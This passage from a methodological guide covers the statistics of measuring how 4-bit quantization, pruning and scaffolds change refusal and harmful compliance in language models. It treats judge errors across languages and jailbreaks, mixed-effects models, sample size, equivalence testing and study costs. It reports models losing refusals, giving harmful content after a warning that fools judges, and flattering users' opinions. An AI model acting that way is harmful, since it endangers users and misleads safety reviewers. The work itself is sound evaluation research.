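Refusal falls from 56% to 48% according to judge 1 and stays at 66% according to judge 2. The reweighted human labels give 61.6% and 62.1%, so they show no sign of a loss. Without reweighting, the human labels give 55% for the first sample and 65% for the second, which would look like a 10-point gain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of a related problem in content moderation. If a judge's errors cluster in certain kinds of content, error rates estimated from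 a convenience sample will be wrong for all the content taken together, and so will any correction based on them.

Choosing the sample this way also gives more precision per label. In the example, labelling only part of the responses adds a standard error of about 1.7 points to the difference between the builds. Labelling 200 responses drawn at random from each build would add about 4.4 points.

### How much refusal 4-bit rounding removed

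Abbas and colleagues used this method on the replies that their eight small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) gave to the 520 harmful requests at each precision. They compared four automated judges. The first searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 refusal phrases. It missed refusals that came after a long preamble, and refusals from one model family that used curly apostrophes in words like "can't". The second was a corrected list that fixed both faults. The third was Llama Guard 3, a small classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe, and the fourth was WildGuard, a larger one that labels refusal and harm separately.

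Two people labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to the harmful requests, without knowing which model or precision had produced each reply. On those 90, the first list found 33% of the refusals and the corrected list found 80%. WildGuard found 95% of the refusals in the 86 replies it judged. The sample deliberately included many difficult replies, so these figures don't describe the judges' accuracy on all 12,480 replies. The table gives the rates for all replies, averaged over the models.

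| Measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Change, 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected keywords | 58.0% | 59.4% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| "Safe", Llama Guard | 65.2% | 66.9% | 61.7% | −3.5 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 60.9% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, human-corrected | 63.6% | 64.8% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, human-corrected | 28.0% | 27.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

4-bit rounding weakened refusal by every judge's measure, but the size of the effect varied by judge. The keyword list recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals. The researchers estimate that 2.6 points of this drop became harmful compliance, 1.0 became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 came from the keyword list's own errors. Counting the whole drop as new harm would overstate the damage by about 80%.

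Changes in refusal also varied widely between models. By the corrected list, refusal fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B but changed by 1.2 points or less in four of the eight models. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the average refusal rate barely changed (18.6% to 19.1%), but it rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another. Only WildGuard judged the replies to these harmless requests, so no second judge supports those changes.

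The human-corrected changes have narrow 95% intervals of 2.8 to 4.4 points for the loss of refusal and 1.7 to 3.5 points for the rise in harmful compliance. The intervals are narrow because the researchers pooled the three precisions, as they had so few human labels. Pooling assumes that replies with the same automated labels were equally likely to be true refusals at 16 bits and at 4. In the invented example, it would apply a rate of 70% to both disagreement groups and produce a false loss of 2.2 points.

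The researchers calculated how wrong the assumption would have to be to change their result. If harmful compliance within each group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16, the estimated rise would disappear, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. The 51 labelled replies at those two precisions gave an estimated difference of 4.9 points, with an interval from −23.1 to 31.0, which is too wide to show whether the assumption holds. The two labellers also agreed only moderately before settling their differences, so the human labels are an imperfect reference.

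The assumption can fail even if the judge works equally well at both precisions. When true refusals become rarer, mistakes make up a larger share of the replies that a judge labels as refusals. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 at both precisions, pooling would shrink a true fall from 60% to 50% to 7.3 points. The corrected loss of 3.6 points could therefore be too small, and some of the 1.1 points attributed to the keyword list could be real. Abbas and colleagues suggest testing the assumption by labelling, at both precisions, the replies whose outcome changed.

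### One effect, from +9.8 to −13.6 points

Multiple-choice tests have no judge in the usual sense, but the rule for reading off the model's answer plays the same part. HaluEval asks a model to choose between a correct answer and an invented one. Under cloze scoring, the program calculates how likely the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the likelier one. Under lettered scoring, the prompt lists the answers as A and B, and the program checks which letter the model prefers. Abbas and colleagues scored the same 2,000 questions with SmolLM2-1.7B at 16 and 4 bits under several rules:

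| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Cloze, averaged over tokens | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, summed over tokens | +0.8 points |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 points |
| Lettered, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

Every change but the second is statistically significant. Part of the explanation is that small models often choose an option for its position rather than its content. HaluEval's original order always puts the correct answer first, and SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in the reverse. Rounding to 4 bits changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, so lettered scores reflected this change as well as any change in knowledge. But position can't be the whole explanation, because lettered and cloze results still differed when every answer had appeared in every position.

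Across 64 comparisons on several tests, the changes measured by cloze and lettered scoring correlated at only 0.10, whereas noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77. A similar problem affected the study's measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The largest apparent loss came from SmolLM2-135M answering "yes" to 19% of yes-or-no questions instead of 58%. Removing that shift turned the loss into a small improvement.

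### Judges that differ by a constant

Judges can also give different scores without changing the comparison between conditions, because an offset that is the same for every condition cancels when a team subtracts one average from another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compared an unmodified model with six cheaper ways of running it, including 4-bit and 3-bit builds. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each response from 1 to 7, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated some of the responses again. On average, Opus 5 scored them 0.36 points lower than Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them 0.02 points higher, but both ranked the conditions in the same order as Sonnet 5.

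Gemini's offset varied between conditions by up to 0.2 points in either direction, which matters when the smallest difference of interest was 0.3, although some of that variation is probably noise. The ratings also measured quality, whereas a safety test needs the offset to stay the same when a modification changes how a model words its refusals. Kaplan also compared two sets of responses from the unmodified model, where the expected difference is zero however biased the judge is. That check measures noise, but it can't reveal an error that appears only with modified builds.

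### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A team that knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the measurement equation for the true rate:

π = (*m* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. In the first example, it corrects the 16-bit model's 61% to 60%. For the 4-bit build, using the judge's sensitivity on that build (0.85) gives the correct 60%, but using its sensitivity on the 16-bit model (0.95) gives 52.9%. Applying the 16-bit model's correction to both builds would therefore increase the false loss from 6 points to 7.1.

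Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a far worse case with real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge's raw labels placed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying a shared correction placed it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies any mismatch. Correcting each model separately avoided the confident error, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

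Fiedler recommends reporting *s* + *c* − 1 for each model, and the difference between models with an interval. Sharing one correction between models can mislead even when that interval includes zero. On mathematics questions the interval included zero, yet the shared correction produced a seemingly clear 9-point difference between two models whose true accuracies were almost equal. A safety team that corrects its rates should therefore have people label responses from each build.

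### Judge error by language

Judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes of two models in ten languages. The judge, a language model, disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It disagreed on at most 5% in the other four languages, including Kiswahili, so the amount of training text in a language is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. Different people annotated each language, so some of the variation may come from differences in their standards.

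The judge often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, and these replies were the most common cause of disagreement. If 4-bit builds write more of them in Japanese, the judge would miss some of the loss of safety in that language. Keyword lists can miss refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, because models tended to decline indirectly in those languages.

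A second judge won't always expose the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), two language models agreed closely about refusals in every language tested, with a kappa of at least 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Native speakers agreed with the main judge about as closely in most of the Indian languages, but in Telugu the kappa was only 0.56. Four prompts caused 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the team could have found most of the trouble by reading a few responses to each prompt. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that judges usually matched people's labels of compliance and refusal more than 85% of the time, but did worse in Igbo.

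A difference in measured safety between languages could come from the model or the judge. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, isolated the judge's effect by translating the same replies into five languages. For requests about violence and other overt harms, each of six judges gave the same refusal label across languages 94% to 99% of the time, and the same safety label 85% to 97% of the time. This suggests refusal is the steadier measure, but the study had no human labels, and a refusal translated from English may be easier to recognise than one a model writes in Telugu.

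### Judge error by attack

Jailbreaks can change the style of a model's replies as well as their content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under several attacks, and tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. One classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Which attacks were hardest to judge also depended on the model, so judge, attack and model interact.

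The title's comparison to a coin flip applies only to difficult cases. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that most judges get right. The study also doesn't measure how often judges miss harmful replies, because nobody labelled the replies that the other judge had not flagged.

Judges do better on a broader mix of replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 400 English replies that included refusals. The best, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of replies and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. On a second set without refusals, about a third of the successes recorded by JailbreakBench's judge were false. JADES came from the same work as the first set, which could have favoured it, but it also did best on the second.

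### When an effect holds under one judge only

The choice of judge can reverse a result. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a repair for fine-tuned models, had three language models judge each response. All three agreed on only 22.4% of items, and for some models, whether the repair seemed to improve safety depended on the judge. The paper relies on a majority vote, which reduces the influence of a single outlying judge but can't remove errors that the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

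A reasonable rule is to call an effect a change in safety only if it has the same direction under two judges of different kinds, such as a classifier and a language model, or if human labels confirm it. When an effect appears under one judge only, the team can take these steps:

1. Check that the judges measure the same thing. A fall in refusal with no rise in harmful compliance may be two correct results.
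2. Test the difference between the judges directly, using the same responses. One significant result and one non-significant result may differ only by chance.
3. Have people label responses from both builds by the two-phase method, without knowing which build wrote them.
4. If the labels confirm the effect, report its human-corrected size. If they show that the judge was wrong, report a change in that judge's score. If they can't settle the matter, report the effect under each judge and call it unconfirmed.

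By this rule, the 17.5-point fall in keyword refusals for Qwen2.5-3B is a change in wording. The largest loss in Kadadekar's audit, 68 points on one measure and 51 by a second judge, counts as a loss of refusal, but its size is uncertain. The team should also name its main judge before scoring anything, because with four judges, one will often show the effect the team expected.

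## Statistical models and sample size

A regression can estimate all the effects in a factorial experiment at once, but its uncertainty estimates are right only if the model reflects how the team collected the data. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, as do responses from the same build, and a mixed-effects model has terms for both kinds of similarity. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that defence testers use such models to account for differences in a system's performance between test days.

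### A model for yes-or-no labels

Suppose a team tests several builds of one base model in English and Swahili, and one judge labels each response as harmful or not. B, C and L stand for bit-width, calibration text and language, coded −1 or +1 as before. For prompt *i* and build *k*, a logistic mixed-effects model is

log-odds(harmful) = β₀ + β₁B + β₂C + β₃L + β₄BC + β₅BL + *u*ᵢ + *v*ₖ

- β₀ is the log-odds of a harmful response for a typical prompt and build, averaged over the levels.
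- β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the main effects. Each is half the change in log-odds between the two levels.
- β₄ and β₅ are the interactions that the team chose to include. Leaving out CL assumes that it is zero.
- *u*ᵢ is how much more often prompt *i* gets a harmful response than a typical prompt does.
- *v*ₖ is how far build *k* happens to fall from what its recipe predicts.

The β terms are fixed effects, which the regression estimates individually. The *u* and *v* terms are random effects. The regression treats them as draws from two normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the spread of each distribution. Random effects suit prompts and builds because the team wants its conclusions to hold for similar prompts and for other builds made with the same recipe.

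The effect of language can also vary between prompts and between builds, so the team should usually let each prompt and each build have its own language effect. The regression can't separate *v* from the interactions if it includes every interaction and each recipe has only one build.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested chatbots in long conversations with simulated users in distress. It used a mixed-effects model for a yes-or-no safety outcome, with the chatbot as a fixed effect and the user's persona and the conversation as random effects. The random effect for conversation accounts for the similarity between turns in the same conversation.

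### Leaving out the random effects

Without the build term, the regression treats thousands of responses from one build as independent tests of its recipe, which is the false replication described earlier. Adding more prompts makes the error worse. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern with judges and the wording of their instructions. In simulations, 95% intervals that ignored these sources of error contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew. In Messing's safety and political-ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Those figures apply to the rates themselves, and a comparison of two builds is less affected because a judge's constant offset cancels.

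Leaving out the prompt term has a different effect. Suppose that going from 8 to 4 bits adds 0.8 to the log-odds for every prompt, and that three kinds of prompt are equally common:

| Prompt | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to refuse | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Typical | 18.2% | 33.2% |
| Hard to refuse | 62.2% | 78.6% |
| Average | 27.2% | 38.1% |

A regression without prompt effects estimates the change in the average rate, from 27.2% to 38.1%, which is 0.5 in log-odds. Both coefficients are correct, since 0.8 describes the change for a given prompt and 0.5 the change in the overall rate. Two studies of the same build could therefore report different coefficients only because one included prompt effects. The safest approach is to convert the fitted model back into average rates and report those too. An interaction can even have opposite signs in log-odds and percentage points, as Uri Simonsohn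 explains on the blog Data Colada.

Cluster-robust standard errors are a simpler alternative to a mixed model. The team fits an ordinary logistic regression and calculates the uncertainty as though all responses to a prompt were one observation. Gringras (2026) preregistered a mixed model for *Safety Under Scaffolding* but used this method instead. It works well when the clusters are hundreds of prompts, but poorly when they are a few builds.

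### Fixed or random base models

A regression that includes base models as a random effect treats them as a sample from a wider population of models, so its conclusion applies to that population. If base models are a fixed effect, the conclusion applies only to the models tested. Messing recommends fixed effects because researchers usually choose models deliberately rather than sampling them.

The number of models also limits precision. Suppose the damage from 4-bit rounding varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with unlimited prompts and builds, a 95% interval for the average damage across the population of models would extend 12.4 points either way with 5 models, 6.4 with 12 and 4.0 with 27. With 5 models, the true standard deviation could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

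A sample of five models can be too small to support a precise estimate. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to produce one answer. In one analysis, Gringras treated five of the models as a random sample and estimated how reliably an overall safety score would rank models, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

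A team with fewer than about ten base models should treat them as fixed, estimate the modification's effect separately for each, and limit its claims to those models. With dozens, it can treat them as random, but the analysis has to let both the starting rate and the modification's effect vary between models. If only the starting rate could vary, the interval for the modification's effect would be too narrow. Even a larger sample may not represent models from other developers. *AMEL* (2026), which studied how earlier messages bias the judgements of 12 models from five providers, used a random effect for the model but did not extend its result to untested families.

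Fixed effects can fail when a model never gives a harmful response. *Lumen-bench* (2026) compared models that use tools across several languages. Three models had no harmful outcomes, so their log-odds were minus infinity and the regression had to exclude them. This left 174,928 observations from 27 models. The odds ratios therefore describe only models that sometimes had harmful outcomes and omit the safest models in the study.

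### Claims about a test and claims about similar prompts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) in February 2026. In this report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the test.

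Benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test's own questions, and generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions too, need different confidence intervals. The usual standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, this formula gives too large a standard error for it. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but the team can narrow the interval by asking each question several times, and narrow it further with a mixed model. Two language models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A safety team usually wants to make claims about generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the team's prompts.

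Keller and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the simpler methods, with narrower intervals. It also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on each question about reading tables but did much better on some of these questions than others. When judging logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions.

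The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. NIST recommends that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. None of the three benchmarks measured refusal. In a safety test, a language model may refuse most prompts every time and answer a few every time, so a normal distribution may fit prompt difficulty badly.

### Partial pooling for cells with few responses

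Some cells in a factorial may have very few responses, perhaps because each one is expensive. The team could take such a cell's rate at face value, which is noisy, or replace it with the rate that the other cells predict, which ignores whatever is special about it. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two. The weight on the cell's own rate is roughly

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

where τ is how much cells typically differ from their predictions and *s* is the cell's standard error.

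Suppose the other cells predict a rate of 20%, the cell's own rate is 40%, and cells typically differ from their predictions by 5 points:

| Responses in the cell | Weight on its own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 24.8% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 32.2% |
| 500 | 0.89 | 37.7% |

This pull towards the prediction, called shrinkage, makes the estimates more accurate on average across many cells, but it can make a dangerous cell look safer than it is. If a cell with 20 responses shows 40% harm, the team should collect more responses there before accepting the shrunken estimate of 24.8%.

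*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) provides software for this kind of analysis. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where one attempt at a task by an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars. Its Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the test, and updates it with the data to produce a full distribution for every cell. The regression can keep a cell with no harmful responses because the other cells and the prior hold its estimate above zero. Luettgau and colleagues say the method stays reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

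With so little data, the prior strongly affects the estimates. In the paper's first example, the prior for the spread between subject areas has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is less than 2 percentage points when the rate is 20%. That example has thousands of responses, so the data could outweigh the prior. If the spread were fixed at 0.1, the pooled estimate for the cell above with 20 responses would be about 20.5%. A team should therefore try a wider prior and report whether its conclusions change.

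*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used partial pooling on a far sparser set of results. Its 29,923 observations covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks, but running every combination once would take about 784,000 runs. The estimates for the missing combinations come entirely from the statistical model.

HiBayES also deals with prompts that nearly always give the same result when repeated. Luettgau and colleagues ran each task in GAIA, a test of AI agents, about ten times, and the models mostly passed every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial regression fits such data poorly, and a beta-binomial regression, which lets the success rate vary more from task to task, predicted the results better. A team that samples each harmful request several times may well see the same pattern.

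### What a share of the variance measures

Papers often rank factors by the share of the variance each explains. Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, built a tool that does this for systems with several parts. They tested it on a program that answers questions using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The full factorial combined three retrieval settings (none, plain search, and search followed by re-ranking), three language models, and a final step that was either on or off. The 18 configurations each answered 50 questions, and a judge scored each of the 900 answers from 0 to 2.

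The table gives partial η² (eta squared), which is the variation due to an effect divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Effect | Partial η² |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 22.8% |
| Language model | 5.2% |
| Retrieval × language model | 1.9% |
| Final step | 0.0% |

The interaction arose because retrieval helped the weakest model most, raising its score by 1.23, compared with 0.65 for the strongest. The final step was designed to return the answer unchanged, and the analysis correctly found no effect (*p* = 0.68).

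Lukassen and colleagues also ran a permutation test. They shuffled the 900 scores at random among the answers, which removes every real effect, and repeated the analysis 500 times. The analysis found false effects 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But the shuffling also removed any similarity between answers to the same question, so the test can't show whether the analysis handles that similarity correctly. According to the output for the main study, the software could not estimate the random effect for questions and used an ordinary analysis of variance instead.

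Retrieval ranks first largely because one of its levels was no retrieval. Average scores were 0.75 with no retrieval, 1.48 with plain search and 1.71 with re-ranking. The published averages imply that if the experiment had included only the two kinds of search, retrieval and the language model would each have explained about 2% of the variance. Retrieval would no longer look like the most important part, even though every part would work as before. Similarly, bit-width will explain much more of the variance in an experiment with a 2-bit level than in one that stops at 4 bits.

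A factor that explains a small share of the variance can also have a large effect. In Gringras's study, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in whether a response was safe, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But changing the scaffold moved one model's score on one benchmark by up to 47.5 points. One scaffold lowered scores by about 19 points on a test of truthfulness and raised them by about 7 on a test of refusals, so much of its effect cancelled out in the average. The share can also be small because yes-or-no outcomes naturally vary a lot. If 20% of answers are harmful, a 5-point effect explains only 0.4% of the variance, although it could mean 50,000 more harmful answers per million requests.

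### How many responses an effect needs

The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size with a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time. The effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power. For a main effect of size δ, with *N* independent responses split equally, this gives

*N* = 2.8² × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

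and for a difference of differences the 4 becomes 16. At a 20% rate, the totals across all cells are:

| Effect | Size | Independent responses | Same prompts in every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 5 points | 2,000 | 940 |
| Difference of differences | 5 points | 8,000 | 3,800 |
| Difference of differences | 2.5 points | 32,000 | 15,000 |

An interaction half as large as a main effect therefore needs 16 times as many responses. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) takes its title from this rule. If a team collects the 2,000 responses that a 5-point main effect needs, and the true interaction is 2.5 points, the team has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. An estimate would have to reach 7 points to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 2.8 times the true value.

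The last column shows the benefit of pairing. It assumes that any two cells give different labels on 15% of prompts, compared with 32% if responses were independent. The required sample size is proportional to this disagreement rate, so pairing cuts it by about half. A pilot can measure the rate, which is likely to be higher between two languages than between two builds.

Variation between builds increases the numbers again. If builds from the same recipe vary by 3 points, as in the earlier example, a 5-point main effect of bit-width needs:

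| Builds per bit-width | Independent responses in all |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 6 | 35,000 |
| 8 | 6,800 |
| 12 | 3,800 |

These figures are slightly too low, because the team also has to estimate the variation between builds from the same builds. In a factorial, the builds at one bit-width can differ in calibration text and model size, so eight builds per bit-width could be two for each combination of text and size. The interaction between bit-width and language needs fewer builds, as in the earlier split-plot example. If builds vary by a further 1 point separately in each language, four builds per bit-width and about 11,700 independent responses are enough to detect a 5-point interaction.

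Repeating the same measurement often adds little precision for the extra work. In Messing's safety data, using three judges and three versions of their instructions cut the projected standard error of the safety rate by 49%, but required nine times as many judgements as using one judge and one version. Adding two more versions and eight repeats of each judgement cut it by only another 5%, and required 120 times as many judgements as using one judge and one version.

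### Testing many effects

Five factors have 5 main effects and 10 two-factor interactions. If none of these 15 effects is real and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives a 54% chance of at least one false positive.

Holm's method keeps that chance at 5%. The team sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. To guarantee 80% power even at the strictest threshold, the team needs about 80% more responses. Dunnett's test is less strict for comparing several builds with one unmodified model because it accounts for the shared baseline. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it to compare several language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

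Luettgau and colleagues argue that a single hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Shrinkage reduces false alarms among many similar cells because it pulls extreme rates towards the rest. It does little to prevent a false alarm about a main effect with a vague prior, and nothing to prevent one caused by trying four judges and reporting the one with the most striking result.

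The team can instead choose a few contrasts before collecting data, such as the main effect of bit-width and its interactions with language and judge. Only those contrasts then need a correction, and the team reports the other effects as exploratory, with their intervals. Kaya did this in stages over five days in November 2026, fixing each test before seeing the data for it. The dated record is in a private repository that readers can ask to see, which is weaker evidence than a public registration. Gringras registered publicly and listed the later changes, including the switch away from the mixed model, so readers can judge them.

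### Showing that a modification is harmless

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two builds are equally safe, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. In an equivalence test, the team first sets a margin, the largest change it would accept, and then has to show that the true change is smaller. The standard method is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, the build passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin.

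People who release compressed models rarely declare an equivalence margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had a margin that was set beforehand. Choosing one afterwards doesn't fix the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed, and correctly presents these margins as limits on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence.

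Singh gives a formula for the number of prompts that a paired test needs if the true difference is zero:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

where *d* is the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ and *m* is the margin. With the typical disagreement of 12% and a margin of 2 points, it gives 1,855 prompts. Singh describes this as 80% power, but it is only 60%, because an estimate can miss the margin on either side. For 80% power, 1.282 has to replace 0.842, which raises the number to about 2,570. The original formula is right for a one-sided claim, that harm has not risen by more than 2 points, and this is often all that a safety team needs to show. In both cases, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts.

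The margin should depend on the starting rate. A rise of 2 percentage points may be tolerable in a model that already complies with 30% of harmful requests, but it doubles the rate in a model that complies with 2%.

HiBayES has a different rule for equivalence, which a safety team should avoid because it makes equivalence easier to claim when one build has had little testing. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. Suppose one build complies with 10 of 50 harmful requests (20%) and another with 300 of 2,000 (15%). The second build's interval lies inside the first's, so they would count as equivalent, even though the true difference could be anywhere from about −6 to +16 percentage points.

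Even a proper test can mislead if it covers only an average. Gringras set a margin of 2 points and found two scaffolds equivalent to using the model directly. One, ReAct, lets the model reason and use tools in a loop, and the other adds a second copy of the model as a critic. Each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points, a change that was statistically significant but within the margin. The changes on each benchmark were:

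| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| Flattering the user's opinions | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6 | +4.1 |
| Refusing the right requests | −5.2 | −0.5 |

The critic made answers to the bias questions much worse and answers to the truthfulness questions better, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A 4-bit build should therefore be called harmless in English and Swahili only if it passes a separate test in each language. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the build must pass both. But if each test has 80% power and the two are independent, a build that is harmless in both languages will pass both tests only 64% of the time, so each language needs more prompts than a single test would to keep the overall power at 80%.

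## A complete design for five factors and its cost

Suppose a research group wants to know whether rounding a chat model to 4 bits makes it comply with more harmful requests, and whether the damage is worse in Swahili than in English. Its study uses the five factors of the running case, with two levels each:

| Factor | −1 | +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-width (B) | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| Calibration text (C) | English | Half English, half Swahili |
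| Size (S) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
| Language of the request (L) | English | Swahili |
| Judge (J) | Classifier | Language model |

Every build uses GPTQ with the same group size and runs in the same engine as the unmodified 16-bit models. The two calibration texts come from one source and are the same length. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, both model sizes kept at least 95% of their above-chance accuracy at 4 bits, so neither is likely to collapse. Calibration language is worth including because nobody has tested whether matching it to the users' language protects refusals.

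### Three separate costs

The machine work in such a study consists of making builds, generating responses and judging them. Adding a bit-width increases all three. Adding a language requires new responses and judgements but no new builds, and adding a judge requires only new judgements. The amount of work therefore depends on which factors the design includes as well as on the number of cells.

Kadadekar recorded all three parts for an audit of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Making 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds took about 12 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), generating 48,603 responses took 35 hours, and labelling 21,096 of them with a local judge took 15 hours. A commercial model then labelled 11,470 responses for about $25. The table converts these records into rates for the plan and roughly doubles the times for builds and responses, because the plan's models are larger and write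 longer replies.

| Item | Kadadekar's rate | Rate in the plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One build | 1.1 GPU-hours | 2 GPU-hours (assumed) | $2.70 |
| 1,000 responses | 0.72 GPU-hours | 1.5 GPU-hours (assumed) | $2.03 |
| 1,000 judgements, classifier | 0.71 GPU-hours | the same | $0.96 |
| 1,000 judgements, language model | $2.18 | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| One human label | none | 2 minutes at $30 an hour (assumed) | $1.00 |

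The GPU price is $1.35 an hour, which is the October price for an A100 (an older data-centre GPU) in Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026). AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a similar price, $1.475, for capacity reserved in advance. Prices for the faster H100 vary much more, so a budget should name the provider and the date. Mills lists the H100 at $2.73 and AWS lists it at $5.19, while EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median of $3.53 for advertised rates in the same month.

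Judging can cost much less than assumed in the table. *CloudGPU API Pricing*, a listing from November 2026, shows the open model gpt-oss-120b at $0.135 per million tokens read and $0.54 per million written. If the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 for each judgement, a thousand judgements cost about 24 cents. The team would first have to check that this model judges Swahili well.

### Counting builds, responses and judgements

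Only bit-width, calibration text and size change the weights, so the full factorial needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 builds. Running each build on every prompt in two languages gives 16 sets of responses, and having two judges score each set gives 32 sets of judgements. With 700 prompts per set, the design produces 11,200 responses and 22,400 judgements.

The half-fraction I = BCLSJ has half as many cells, but most of the work remains:

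| | Full factorial | Half-fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 32 | 16 |
| Builds | 8 | 8 |
| Sets of responses | 16 | 16 |
| Sets of judgements | 32 | 16 |
| Cost | $80 | $62 |

Leaving out half of the cells reduces an already small cost by 22%, but it stops the team from comparing two judges on the same responses.

A team should therefore apply the fraction only to the factors that need new builds, and fully cross languages and judges. The five-factor study has only three such factors, so a half-fraction would be resolution III, and the study should run every cell instead.

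### Six factors that need new builds

Fractional designs become useful when the group adds quantizer (Q, GPTQ or AWQ), pruning (P, none or 30% of the weights) and fine-tuning (F, without or with). Six factors then change the weights, which gives 64 possible builds. Language and judge stay fully crossed, so every build still has two sets of responses and four sets of judgements.

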